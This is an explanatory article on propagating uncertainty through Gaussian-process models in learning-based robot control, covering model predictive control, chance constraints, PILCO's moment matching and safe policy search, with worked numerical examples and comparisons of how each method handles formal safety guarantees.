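# Approximate uncertainty propagation in learning-based robot control: practical success and missing safety guarantees

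## Learned models, multi-step prediction and what a safety guarantee says

In learning-based control, a machine's controller uses a model built partly from data. Physical equations describe much of the behaviour of a wheeled robot, a drone or a chemical reactor, but they usually leave out friction, wear, wind and uneven ground, so engineers fit a statistical model to recorded motion to fill the gap. The controller uses the combined model to predict the result of each candidate action and picks the action with the best prediction. Data never determine a model completely, so safe operation also requires an estimate of how wrong the predictions may be several steps into the future. In general, nobody can compute that estimate exactly. The designers of most systems that work on real robots approximate it, and in doing so give up any proof that the robot will stay within its safety limits.

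### A robot that must stay on a path

The running example in *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) is a two-wheeled robot that follows a line on the ground. The robot's lateral error $\varepsilon_L$ is its distance from the line, and its heading error $\varepsilon_H$ is the angle between its direction of travel and the line. At forward speed $v$, the lateral error changes at the rate $v \sin \varepsilon_H$, and the heading error changes at the yaw rate, which the controller commands. At 1 metre per second, with time steps of 0.1 seconds and a heading error of 0.1 radians (a little under six degrees), the robot drifts about 1 cm further from the line at every step.

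On a flat floor that is nearly the whole story. On gravel or a side slope the wheels slip, and no textbook formula gives the slip for this robot on this ground. The usual remedy is to add a term for whatever the physics leaves out:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + B_d\big(g(x_k, u_k) + w_k\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ (the two errors), $u_k$ is the control input, and $f$ is the nominal model, the simple physics. The function $g$ is unknown. The matrix $B_d$ applies the correction to the parts of the state that need it, and $w_k$ is process noise, a random disturbance drawn afresh at each step and usually assumed Gaussian with mean zero. The function $g$ cannot be measured directly, but subtracting the nominal prediction from the state the robot actually reached gives one noisy sample of it per step. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan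 and Zeilinger, 2017) and the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) both set up the problem this way. The review adds the common assumption that the sensors measure the state without error.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses such a model to choose steering commands. At each time step, the controller measures the state and searches for the sequence of inputs over the next $N$ steps (the prediction horizon) that minimises an objective, for instance the squared lateral error plus a penalty on abrupt steering, subject to limits on the state and the inputs. It applies only the first input, then measures the state again and solves the problem anew. Replanning reduces the effect of prediction errors, since a poor prediction for the tenth step does little harm if nine new measurements arrive before it. The controller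 still needs to look ahead, because a robot that enters a bend too fast may have no safe input left by the time the next measurement shows the problem.

### The Gaussian process posterior

Much of the work on learned dynamics in MPC represents $g$ by a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Write $z$ for the input, here the state and the control together. A kernel $k(z, z')$ fixes how strongly the values at two inputs correlate before any data arrive, and the most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

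$$k(z,z') = \lambda \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\eta}\right),$$

under which nearby inputs have similar outputs. Given $N_d$ measurements $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule yields another Gaussian at every input, with mean and variance

$$\mu(z) = k_z^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_z^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_z,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of data points and $k_z$ those between the data points and $z$.

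With one data point, the formulas can be evaluated on a pocket calculator. Let the slip depend only on the lateral error, set $\lambda$ and $\eta$ to 1 in arbitrary units, and let the noise variance be 0.1. Suppose the robot has driven one step at $z = 0$ and slipped by 1.1. Then $\mu(z) = e^{-z^2/2}$ and $s^2(z) = 1 - e^{-z^2}/1.1$. At the measurement, the mean is 1.00 and the variance is 0.09. One unit away, the mean is 0.61 and the variance is 0.67. Three units away, the GP has nearly returned to the prior, with mean 0.01 and variance 1.00.

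With a second measurement of 0.3 at $z = 2$, the point $z = 1$ lies midway between the two measured points, so the matrix inverse reduces to division by $1.1 + e^{-2} = 1.235$. The mean at $z = 1$ becomes $0.607 \times (1.1 + 0.3)/1.235 = 0.69$, and the variance falls to $1 - 2 \times 0.607^2/1.235 = 0.40$.

The variance formula uses the places where the robot drove but not the slips measured there. If the second slip had been 30 instead of 0.3, the error bar at $z = 1$ would have the same width, unless somebody refitted $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\sigma^2$. Engineers usually set these parameters by maximising the likelihood of the data. The width of every later safety margin depends on this fit, but Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the search can end in a poor local optimum.

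The variance here has two sources, and more driving reduces only one of them. If the robot repeats the step at $z = 0$ a hundred times, the posterior variance there falls from 0.09 to 0.001, because this variance is model uncertainty, or ignorance of a fixed function, which data remove. The process noise in the next step still has variance 0.1, however much data the robot collects. Process noise, such as a gust of wind, is also independent from one step to the next, whereas a model that underestimates the slip at some spot will underestimate it again whenever the robot returns. Most multi-step methods ignore this persistence and treat the model's errors at successive steps as unrelated. A small one-dimensional system will later show the effect of this simplification.

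### From one step to several

Predicting one step ahead is easy. The robot's present state is a known number, the GP returns a Gaussian at that input, and the next state is the nominal prediction plus a Gaussian correction. For the step after that, the input to the GP is the uncertain state just predicted. Averaging over it gives

$$p(g) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(g;\, \mu(z), s^2(z)\big)\, p(z)\, dz .$$

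For each fixed $z$, the integrand is a Gaussian in $g$. But $\mu$ and $s^2$ also depend on $z$ through the exponentials in the kernel, so the integral generally has no closed form. In an early treatment of the problem, *Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs*, Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues called the integral analytically intractable and looked for approximations.

The result is also no longer Gaussian, because the integral mixes infinitely many Gaussians with different means and variances, and such a mixture can take almost any shape. Scampicchio and colleagues fit a GP to 15 points and feed it a Gaussian input with mean 5 and variance 0.09, and the output distribution has two peaks. A robot whose predicted position straddles the border between tarmac and gravel would give a similar distribution, because its slip will be either small or large and seldom in between. The third step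 must then start from this two-peaked distribution.

One way to avoid the integral is to train a separate model for each number of steps ahead, so that each model's input is the known present state and the planned actions. Every prediction is then exactly Gaussian. But each further step makes the input longer and the function more complicated, and Girard and colleagues add that longer horizons need more training data. Most GP controllers therefore iterate a one-step model, even though this makes its input uncertain.

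What survives exactly is a pair of identities for the mean and variance of the output, which follow from the laws of total expectation and total variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}_z[\mu(z)], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[g] = \mathbb{E}_z[s^2(z)] + \mathrm{Var}_z[\mu(z)].$$

The variance is the GP's posterior variance averaged over the robot's possible positions, plus the variance of its posterior mean across those positions. Suppose that after one step the robot is at $z = 0$ or $z = 1$ with equal probability, and that the GP has the single measurement from above. The average posterior variance is $(0.091 + 0.666)/2 = 0.378$. The posterior mean is 1.00 at one position and 0.61 at the other, which adds 0.039, for a total of 0.417. A planner that evaluated the GP only at the average position, $z = 0.5$, would get a variance of 0.292, 30 per cent too small.

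The next state adds the slip to the old position, so its variance also depends on the covariance between the two. If the robot heads straight along the path, the nominal model does not change the lateral error, and the variance of the new position is the sum of the old position's variance (0.25), the slip variance (0.417), the noise variance (0.1) and twice the covariance between position and slip. In this example the robot slips less the further out it is, so the covariance is negative and the total is 0.57. Omitting the covariance would give 0.77. On ground where slip increases towards the edge, the same omission would make the predicted spread too narrow. Hewing and colleagues therefore stress these covariances wherever a GP corrects a nominal model.

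Girard and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring input uncertainty by predicting up to ten steps ahead on a simulated pH neutralisation process, a standard benchmark from chemical engineering. The naive method fed each predicted mean back into the GP as if it were a measurement, and its error bars were unrealistically small. On a second benchmark, a chaotic time series, they propagated both mean and variance for a hundred steps, and the resulting error bars enclosed random samples from the true distribution. This is encouraging for the Gaussian approximation, but two simulated series are weak evidence about robots.

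The identities are exact, but using them requires computing averages over $z$. These averages have closed forms when the kernel is squared-exponential and the input is Gaussian, and the policy-learning algorithm PILCO relies on them. Other methods linearize the functions or evaluate them at a few chosen points. In nearly every case, the designer then approximates the resulting distribution by a Gaussian with the computed mean and variance, and uses that Gaussian as the input to the next step. Any error from this approximation carries into all later steps, and the identities do not bound it.

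The predicted spread also depends on what the planner assumes about the robot's future corrections. Hewing and colleagues simulated a mass pushed along a line by a force, with a GP model of its friction. When the force sequence was fixed in advance, the spread across repeated runs could grow rapidly, but a simple feedback law that countered each deviation limited it. A real robot will correct itself, so a plan that ignores these corrections overestimates the danger and makes the controller too cautious. The common compromise is to include a fixed linear feedback law in the prediction and optimise only the average input.

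### Chance constraints

Suppose a ditch runs 30 cm to the left of the line. Under Gaussian uncertainty no plan can exclude the ditch with certainty, because a bell curve has no end. The planner imposes a chance constraint instead, a requirement that the robot stay on the near side with at least a stated probability $p$. If the predicted lateral error has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the requirement becomes

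$$m + \Phi^{-1}(p)\, s \le 30\ \text{cm},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $p = 0.95$ it equals 1.64. With a standard deviation of 5 cm the predicted mean must stay within 21.8 cm, and further along the horizon, where the standard deviation may have grown to 10 cm, within 13.6 cm. Engineers call this constraint tightening. It is the point at which the propagated variance acts on the robot, and a variance that is too small shifts the plan towards the ditch.

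The factor 1.64 holds for a Gaussian. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality covers every distribution with the given mean and variance, but it requires 4.36 standard deviations for the same 95 per cent, which would leave the robot 8.2 cm. Scampicchio and colleagues describe Chebyshev margins as very conservative, and most applications use the Gaussian factor. Even the larger margin is valid only if the mean and variance are right.

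Wide margins can leave the planner with no admissible plan. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a study of batch processes in chemical production, reports this problem where data were sparse and limits tight. It replaced selected limits with heavy penalties in the objective function for violating them. The controller then always has a plan to follow, but the paper acknowledges that the stated confidence no longer holds for those limits.

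It is easier to overlook whether the 95 per cent applies to each step or to the whole run. Hewing and colleagues require $\Pr(x_i \in \mathcal{X}) \ge p$ for each step $i$ separately, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the allowed region. Scampicchio and colleagues state the underlying problem as $\Pr(x_i \in \mathcal{X} \text{ for all } i) \ge p$, which covers the whole run. Most people would take "95 per cent safe" to mean the whole run. Over twenty steps, a 5 per cent risk at each step is compatible with very different outcomes. If the failures were independent, 36 per cent of runs would have no failures. If they always occurred in the same runs, 95 per cent would have none, and if no two ever occurred in the same run, every run would have one.

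Boole's inequality bounds the probability of any failure by the sum of the failure probabilities at the individual steps. Allowing a risk of 0.25 per cent at each of twenty steps therefore keeps the total risk to at most 5 per cent. This raises the factor in the constraint from 1.64 to 2.81 and, for a standard deviation of 5 cm, the margin from 8 to 14 cm. As runs get longer, each step's equal share of the risk shrinks towards zero, so the method cannot cover unlimited operation. No method can guarantee safety over an unlimited run if the process noise is Gaussian. On a path of finite width, every step then carries some minimum chance of a push that throws the robot off wherever it stands, and over an endless run such a push is certain to occur. Proofs that cover unlimited operation therefore assume bounded noise.

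### What a proof must supply

Proving that the real robot stays on its path requires a valid error bound for the learned model, a valid way to propagate that bound over time, a guarantee that the controller will always find a feasible plan, and proof that the constraints hold for the robot itself as well as for the predictions.

The proof requires a set $\mathcal{G}(z)$ around the prediction at each input $z$ such that, with probability at least $p$, the true $g(z)$ lies in $\mathcal{G}(z)$ for every $z$ simultaneously. A separate 95 per cent interval at each input is not enough, because any one interval may miss the true value, and an optimiser that searches through thousands of candidate plans will tend to select inputs where the model's error makes a plan look better than it is. Theorems that provide such sets exist for GPs, under assumptions about the complexity of $g$ that are hard to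 check in practice.

Given such a set, Scampicchio and colleagues lay out a short argument. Call the event that $g$ stays inside the set $\Delta$. Design the controller so that it keeps the limits for every function inside the set. Then

$$\Pr(\text{safe at all steps}) \ge \Pr(\text{safe at all steps} \mid \Delta)\,\Pr(\Delta) \ge 1 \times p .$$

The function stays the same throughout the run, so the 5 per cent risk that it lies outside the set applies only once and is not divided among steps. The guarantee therefore covers the whole run, however long it is. Model error persists from step to step, which the usual step-by-step recursion ignores but which helps the proof here.

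Carrying the bound forward means computing, for each future step, a region that contains every state the robot could reach under any function in the set. A variance computed through repeated Gaussian approximation does not provide such a region. Hewing and colleagues write that strict over-approximations exist but are typically very conservative and slow to compute, and that they chose faster approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees". A popular compromise is to cut off the tails of the Gaussian and treat what remains as a hard bound. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, this is reliable for one-step predictions but fails over several steps.

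Even perfect predictions would not guarantee that the controller always has a valid plan. For example, a robot might be driving at 2 metres per second towards an obstacle 1.8 metres away, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second and a planning horizon of one second. Full braking would carry it 1.5 metres within the horizon, so the planner has a valid plan, but the robot needs 2 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from the start and replans every tenth of a second, at 0.4 seconds the planner can no longer find a plan that avoids a collision. Recursive feasibility, the property that a valid plan now implies a valid plan at every later step, rules this out. The standard way to obtain it is to require each plan to end in a terminal set, a region in which a known backup controller can hold the robot indefinitely. In this example, the set could contain the states in which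 the robot is standing still at a distance from the obstacle.

Learning complicates this, because a model update between two steps can invalidate the fallback plan. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) finds that earlier robust GP controllers are often too conservative, don't allow updates during operation, or cannot ensure recursive feasibility. It proves recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction for its own formulation, at a probability the user chooses, while the GP continues to learn.

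The chance constraint inside a planner applies to the states predicted by the GP. It applies to the robot itself only if the real $g$ is the sort of function that the GP treats as plausible. A GP whose kernel assumes smooth variation will make confident errors at a sharp border between tarmac and gravel, and the 95 per cent in the constraint then has no fixed relation to how often the robot satisfies it. Scampicchio and colleagues describe sampling-based controllers with proofs that their limits hold over the whole run, but these proofs assume that the real system follows the fitted GP exactly. Wang and Zhang hold that a GP and its variance do not by themselves establish stability or constraint satisfaction. They apply this view to their own example of a vehicle platoon, where the controller widens the gaps between vehicles as the predicted variance grows. They write that the platoon's safety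 remains conditional on the Gaussian approximation, the chosen probability level and how faithfully the GP represents its own uncertainty.

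## PILCO: policy learning with moment matching

PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control) is a learning method built on the closed-form averages for the squared-exponential kernel (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011). It starts with no nominal model, simulator or demonstrations, and it learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum from 17.5 seconds of motion. PILCO learns a policy, a fixed rule that turns the measured state into a control input. It improves the policy between runs and, unlike MPC, does no planning while the robot moves.

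### The learning loop

The robot first applies a sequence of random inputs. PILCO then fits a GP to the recorded data to predict the change in state, $\Delta_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, from the current state and input. The GP has a prior mean of zero, so it predicts no change in state far from the data.

PILCO then predicts the effect of a candidate policy entirely on the computer. It starts with a Gaussian distribution over starting states and computes the distribution of inputs the policy would choose. It approximates state and input together by a joint Gaussian, passes this through the GP, and computes the mean and variance of the next state. It then replaces the true distribution of the next state with the Gaussian that has this mean and variance, which is called moment matching. PILCO repeats these steps up to the prediction horizon. For a pendulum task with a horizon of 2.5 seconds and ten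 decisions per second, this produces a chain of 25 Gaussians. Each predicted input depends on the predicted state, so the predicted spread accounts for the corrections the policy will make.

The policy's score is the sum of the expected costs of the Gaussians in the chain. Every step in the chain is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to the policy's parameters. A standard optimiser uses this gradient to adjust the parameters until the score stops improving. The robot runs the new policy only after the optimiser has finished, and runs it once. PILCO then fits a GP to all the data so far and repeats the loop. The analytic gradient makes large policies practical. One of PILCO's policies had 1,816 parameters, whereas *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) puts the practical limit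 for search methods based on sampled trajectories at a few tens.

PILCO enforces input limits by passing the policy's output through a bounded function, so the policy can never command more force than the motors can deliver. It has no similar mechanism to guarantee state limits, and the basic version has no state constraints.

PILCO's cost function sometimes rewards uncertainty, which a chance constraint never does. At distance $d$ from the target the cost is $1 - \exp(-d^2/2\sigma_c^2)$, which is zero at the target and levels off at 1 far away. If $\sigma_c = 1$ and the predicted mean lies 3 units from the target, a predicted variance of 0.1 gives an expected cost of 0.98, while a variance of 4 gives 0.82 because part of the wider distribution reaches the target. With the mean exactly on the target, the smaller variance gives the lower expected cost, 0.05 compared with 0.55. Deisenroth and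 colleagues value this preference for uncertainty far from the target as automatic exploration, because the robot visits places where the model is uncertain and the new data improve the model there.

### One step in closed form

Let the state be a single number $z$ with a Gaussian distribution of mean $m$ and variance $v$, and leave out the control input. The GP's posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points, $\mu(z) = \sum_i \beta_i k(z_i, z)$ with $\beta = (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$. The expected change of state is therefore $\sum_i \beta_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the average of $k(z_i, z)$ over the distribution of $z$. As a function of $z$, the squared-exponential kernel is a bell curve with centre $z_i$ and variance $\eta$. Multiplying two bell curves and integrating gives a third, whose variance is the sum of the two:

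$$q_i = \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\eta + v}}\, \exp\left(-\frac{(z_i - m)^2}{2(\eta + v)}\right).$$

Uncertainty about the input thus lowers and widens every kernel, and at $v = 0$ the formula returns the ordinary kernel value.

The variance requires the average of a product of two kernels. This is another integral over bell curves:

$$Q_{ij} = \lambda^2 \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\eta + 2v}}\, \exp\left(-\frac{(z_i - z_j)^2}{4\eta} - \frac{(\bar z_{ij} - m)^2}{\eta + 2v}\right),$$

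where $\bar z_{ij}$ is the midpoint between $z_i$ and $z_j$. The two parts of the output variance follow directly:

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(z)] = \lambda - \mathrm{tr}\big((K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} Q\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\mu(z)] = \beta^\top Q \beta - (\beta^\top q)^2 .$$

The covariance between the old state and its change is $\frac{v}{\eta + v}\sum_i \beta_i q_i (z_i - m)$. With several state variables, the same steps produce matrices. PILCO fits a separate GP to each variable, but the predicted changes still covary because all the GPs receive the same uncertain input.

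Suppose the slip model has a single measurement of 1.1 at $z = 0$, with $\lambda = \eta = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.1, so that $\beta = 1$. Suppose also that the robot's predicted position has mean 0 and variance 1. Then $q = 1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ and $Q = 1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$. The expected slip is 0.71. Its variance is the sum of 0.48 from the GP's own uncertainty and 0.08 from the variation of the mean, which is 0.55 when the terms are added before rounding. The covariance is zero by symmetry, so the next position has mean 0.71 and variance $1 + 0.55 + 0.10 = 1.65$. Linearisation would use the flat tangent at $z = 0$ and give a slip variance of 0.09.

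The input to the second step has mean 0.71 and variance 1.65. The formulas give an expected slip of 0.56 with variance 0.73 and a covariance of −0.25 with the position, because the predicted slip shrinks as the robot moves out. The position after two steps has mean 1.27 and variance $1.65 + 0.73 + 0.10 - 0.49 = 1.99$.

Moment matching is slow because of the matrix $Q$, which has an entry for every pair of data points, and PILCO needs one such matrix for every pair of state variables. Deisenroth and colleagues found linearisation five to ten times faster than moment matching. Once they had 300 data points, they switched to a sparse GP, which summarises the data.

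These formulas come from time-series forecasting. Girard, Rasmussen and Roderick Murray-Smith worked on multi-step prediction in 2002 and 2003, and Deisenroth and Rasmussen extended the results of a 2003 paper by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Girard and others to several state variables and to control inputs. Control is a more demanding use because the forecasts affect what happens. PILCO searches for the policy with the best forecast, so a forecast that is wrong in a policy's favour can decide which policy the robot runs.

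### What the chain of Gaussians leaves out

The mean and variance of a step are exact only if its input is Gaussian, which is no longer true after the first step. Deisenroth and Mohamed (2012) point out in *Expectation Propagation in Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* that a Gaussian output would be correct only if the next state depended linearly on the present one. Moment matching therefore involves an "implicit linearization", even though it never computes a tangent.

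Losing the distribution's shape can matter a great deal for safety. For example, suppose a pendulum can swing up on either side, and its tip ends near −1 or +1 with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The matched Gaussian has the correct mean of 0 and the correct standard deviation of 1.005. If there is an obstacle between 0.8 and 1.2, the pendulum hits it in 48 per cent of runs, but the probability under the Gaussian is only 10 per cent.

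Deisenroth and colleagues saw such a split in a simulated double pendulum. Early in learning, the actual runs fell into separate groups, but PILCO predicted one wide Gaussian. Later, the runs stayed together and the Gaussian fitted them well. The researchers attribute this to expected cost, which is high for a wide distribution near the target, so the optimiser favours policies that send every run along the same path. As the policy improves, it also makes the approximation more accurate, which is a real strength of the method. However, the approximation is least accurate in the first few runs, when the policy is also at its worst.

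Like most multi-step methods, PILCO also treats the model's errors at successive steps as unrelated (the independence assumption). Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that this can make the predicted uncertainty too small, but they also observe that moment matching is typically conservative, and they report simulations in which the predictions were usually not overconfident. The two errors may well offset each other in practice, but there is no guarantee that they will for a new robot. The obstacle example also shows that the estimated collision risk can be far too low even when the variance is correct.

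One reply to the problem of shape is to compute the integral numerically. Julia Vinogradska and colleagues do this in *Numerical Quadrature for Probabilistic Policy Search*. Quadrature replaces an integral with a weighted sum over a few chosen inputs, called nodes. Each node sends one Gaussian through the GP, and the predicted distribution is the weighted mixture, which can have several peaks. They report more accurate multi-step predictions and better policies. (PETS, a method that sends random samples through an ensemble of neural networks, can also represent several peaks.)

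Quadrature, however, only approximates the moments. In the slip example, the standard three-node rule gives an expected slip of 0.74, while the exact value is 0.71. More nodes reduce the error, but a full grid with three nodes per dimension needs 531,441 nodes for a state with twelve variables. Even an accurate integral keeps the independence assumption, because it is defined with a new draw of the model error at each step.

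### Results from seconds of data

The experiments cover several simulations and two real machines, a cart-pole system and a robot arm. In the cart-pole task, a motor pushes a cart along a track, and the policy must swing a freely hanging pendulum upright and keep it there. The arm, a plastic model costing about 370 dollars, has no joint sensors and must stack foam blocks using a depth camera that locates the block in its gripper. Deisenroth and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five blocks.

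| Task | System | Runs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | real | at most 10 | 17.5 s |
| Block stacking | real | 10 per block | 50 s per block, 230 s in total |
| Swing-up of a double pendulum on a cart | simulated | 20–30 | 60–90 s |
| Riding a unicycle | simulated | about 20 | 20–30 s |

The total for the arm is less than five times 50 seconds because all five policies shared the first random run. Deisenroth and Rasmussen also compared PILCO with published methods that learned the cart-pole task from scratch, and PILCO needed at most a tenth as much interaction as any of them.

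These figures measure how quickly PILCO learns, and it failed many times while learning. The unicycle quickly fell over in all five initial random runs. The finished policy kept it upright in about 93 per cent of 1,000 test runs. In some of the remaining runs, no policy could have recovered from the starting state, given the limits on the motors.

Deisenroth and colleagues tested whether model uncertainty contributes anything by repeating the simulated cart-pole task with only the GP's mean. They still propagated the spread of starting states but set the model uncertainty to zero. The full method succeeded in 94.52 per cent of tests, and the version without model uncertainty succeeded in none. Random pushes almost never bring the pendulum near the upright position, so the first model has no data there. Without a variance, the method treats an essentially arbitrary predicted path as certain.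 That path stays far from the target, where the cost function is flat, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow.

This is strong evidence that PILCO needs some measure of model uncertainty, but much weaker evidence that the variance is the right size, because any spread wide enough to reach the target would give the optimiser a gradient. A second comparison tests the size more directly. Linearisation, which tends to underestimate the variance, had a success rate of about 83 per cent on the cart-pole, against about 95 per cent with moment matching. On the double pendulum, the rates were about 80 and 95 per cent. Deisenroth and colleagues attribute the difference largely to overconfident predictions that trap the optimiser in poor local solutions. A more accurate variance therefore helps, but a method that often gets the variance wrong can still learn the task most of the time.

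### Versions with safety limits

The simplest way to keep PILCO away from an obstacle is to add a penalty to the cost function. Deisenroth and colleagues did this with the robot arm and report no collisions, even during training. While the model was uncertain, its wide predicted distributions overlapped the obstacle, so the policy kept the arm away. But the penalty is only one term in the cost function, and a large enough reduction in the other terms can outweigh it.

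Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, add a check before every run. From the chain of Gaussians they compute the probability $q_t$ that the state is safe at step $t$, and multiply:

$$Q = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t .$$

The optimiser maximises expected reward plus $\xi Q$, where the weight $\xi$ sets the importance of safety. If the resulting policy has a $Q$ below a threshold, typically 0.9, the robot does not run it, and the algorithm raises $\xi$ and searches again. If $Q$ is comfortably high, the robot runs the policy and the algorithm lowers $\xi$ to give reward more relative weight.

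The product treats safety at different steps as independent, but this does little harm. If the product is 0.9, the risks at the individual steps sum to at most $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$, so by Boole's inequality the risk over the whole run is at most 10.5 per cent, however the failures at different steps depend on one another. The main weakness is that the probabilities $q_t$ come from moment matching and the current GP, and are subject to the errors of both. Polymenakos and colleagues promise safe policies only "according to the current GP model".

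The first test is a simulated junction, where the policy must drive a car across without hitting another. Training ran 48 times with at most 15 crossings each. The checked version had 30 collisions in 526 crossings, or 5.7 per cent, which is within the permitted 10 per cent. Fixed penalty weights gave 614 collisions in 720 crossings at a weight of 1, 32 at a weight of 10 and 81 at a weight of 20. The best fixed weight was slightly safer than the check, at 4.4 per cent, but had a higher average cost. Unlike a fixed penalty, the check doesn't require knowing the best weight in advance.

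In a simulation of two heated rooms, plain PILCO broke the temperature limit in 4.5 of 5 episodes on average, while the checked version never did and had practically the same tracking error. The checked version did worse on a simulated swimming robot with limits on its joint angles. Over ten repetitions, it broke a limit in an average of one episode out of at most ten, reaching the maximum permitted risk. The junction and the heating system both have linear dynamics, under which a Gaussian stays nearly Gaussian, while the swimmer's dynamics are nonlinear. The theory of moment matching would suggest this pattern, but three simulations are too few to confirm it.

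The check also requires some initial data. The swimmer's first ten episodes used random inputs, and the violation count excludes them.

In *Gaussian Process Model Predictive Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, Cao, Lai and Alam (2016) use the same predictions inside MPC. They combine the predicted mean and the square root of the predicted covariance into one enlarged state. A fixed formula gives the next mean and covariance from the current ones, so the uncertain system becomes a deterministic one with more variables, and ordinary MPC methods apply. They linearise the enlarged system to make each optimisation fast, and test the controller on two simulated tracking tasks.

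Sanket Kamthe and Deisenroth, in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Model Predictive Control* (2017), build a deterministic system of this kind from PILCO's moment-matching formulas. They show that it is regular enough for Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical theorem that gives necessary conditions for an optimal sequence of inputs. The result applies to optimal plans for the predicted means and covariances. It does not bound how far the robot's actual behavior can differ from those predictions, so a plan can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still take the robot past its limits.

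## Miniature race cars: linearised uncertainty in model predictive control

Unlike PILCO, which computes its policy between runs, the controller that Hewing and colleagues built for remote-controlled miniature cars had to produce a new plan every 20 milliseconds while the car was moving. Each plan covered 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. To propagate the uncertainty through those steps, they used linearisation, which is faster than moment matching and replaces the functions in the prediction with their tangents at the predicted mean.

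### Two recursions for the variance

Let $m_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ be the predicted mean and covariance of the state at step $k$, and suppose the planner fixes the inputs $u_k$ in advance. The two cheapest methods in the paper predict the mean in the same way, by evaluating the physics and the GP at the current mean:

$$m_{k+1} = f(m_k, u_k) + B_d\, \mu(m_k, u_k).$$

They differ in the covariance. The mean-equivalent method evaluates the GP's variance $S$ at the mean as well, and treats the GP's correction as unrelated to the state:

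$$\Sigma_{k+1} = F_k \Sigma_k F_k^\top + B_d\big(S(m_k, u_k) + \Sigma_w\big)B_d^\top .$$

Here $F_k$ holds the slopes of the nominal model with respect to the state, and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the process noise. The first-order Taylor method also uses the slopes $D_k$ of the GP's posterior mean:

$$\Sigma_{k+1} = (F_k + B_d D_k)\, \Sigma_k\, (F_k + B_d D_k)^\top + B_d\big(S(m_k, u_k) + \Sigma_w\big)B_d^\top .$$

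Wang and Zhang derive the Taylor formula from the law of total variance. They replace the average of the GP's variance with its value at the mean, and $f$ and $\mu$ with their tangents, so the predicted mean of the next state is linear in the current state. Multiplying out the formula's first term gives two cross terms containing both $F_k$ and $D_k$. These are the covariance between the physics model's prediction and the GP's correction, and the mean-equivalent method drops them.

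The slip model with a single measurement of 1.1 at $z = 0$ shows the effect of the omission. The robot drives straight, so the nominal model leaves its position unchanged and $F = 1$. Suppose its predicted position has mean 1 and variance 0.25. At $z = 1$ the GP has mean 0.61, variance 0.67 and slope −0.61, so both methods predict a new mean of 1.61. The mean-equivalent variance is $0.25 + 0.67 + 0.10 = 1.02$. The Taylor formula gives 0.80, because a robot that is further out slips less, which shrinks the old variance to $(1 - 0.61)^2 \times 0.25 = 0.04$.

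On the other side of the line, at mean −1, the slip has the same size and direction but its slope is +0.61. A robot that is further ahead now slips more, and the spread grows. The Taylor variance rises to 1.41, while the mean-equivalent variance stays at 1.02. PILCO's closed-form moments provide the correct values for a Gaussian input:

| Predicted position | Mean-equivalent | Taylor | Correct variance |
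|---|---|---|---|
| mean 1, variance 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| mean −1, variance 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| mean 0, variance 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.65 |

With one state and $F = 1$, the mean-equivalent variance is larger than the Taylor variance when the slope lies between −2 and 0, and smaller for any other nonzero slope. It therefore overestimates the uncertainty where the learned correction shrinks deviations and underestimates it where the correction amplifies them. In the last row the tangent is flat, so the two methods give the same variance. That variance is far too small because the tangent does not capture the curvature of the slip, and the variance at the mean does not capture how quickly the GP's uncertainty grows away from its only measurement.

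Hewing and colleagues compare the methods over one step on their model of a mass with friction. The mean-equivalent prediction is very conservative, while the Taylor and moment-matching predictions look alike. In places, the Taylor Gaussian is closer than the moment-matching one to the true distribution, which is not Gaussian. Both recursions add $S$ at every step and so make the independence assumption.

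### From a covariance to a distance from the wall

Suppose the car must stay on one side of a straight wall, $h^\top x \le b$, where $h$ has length 1 and points at the wall. Under the Gaussian approximation, $h^\top x_k$ is a single Gaussian number with mean $h^\top m_k$ and variance $h^\top \Sigma_k h$, so the tightened constraint has the same form as for the ditch beside the path:

$$h^\top m_k \le b - \Phi^{-1}(p)\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma_k h}.$$

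Only position uncertainty in the direction of the wall affects the car's safety margin. If the standard deviation of the car's position is 10 cm along its direction of travel and 3 cm across it, a 95 per cent constraint requires a margin of 16.4 cm from a wall straight ahead and 4.9 cm from a wall alongside.

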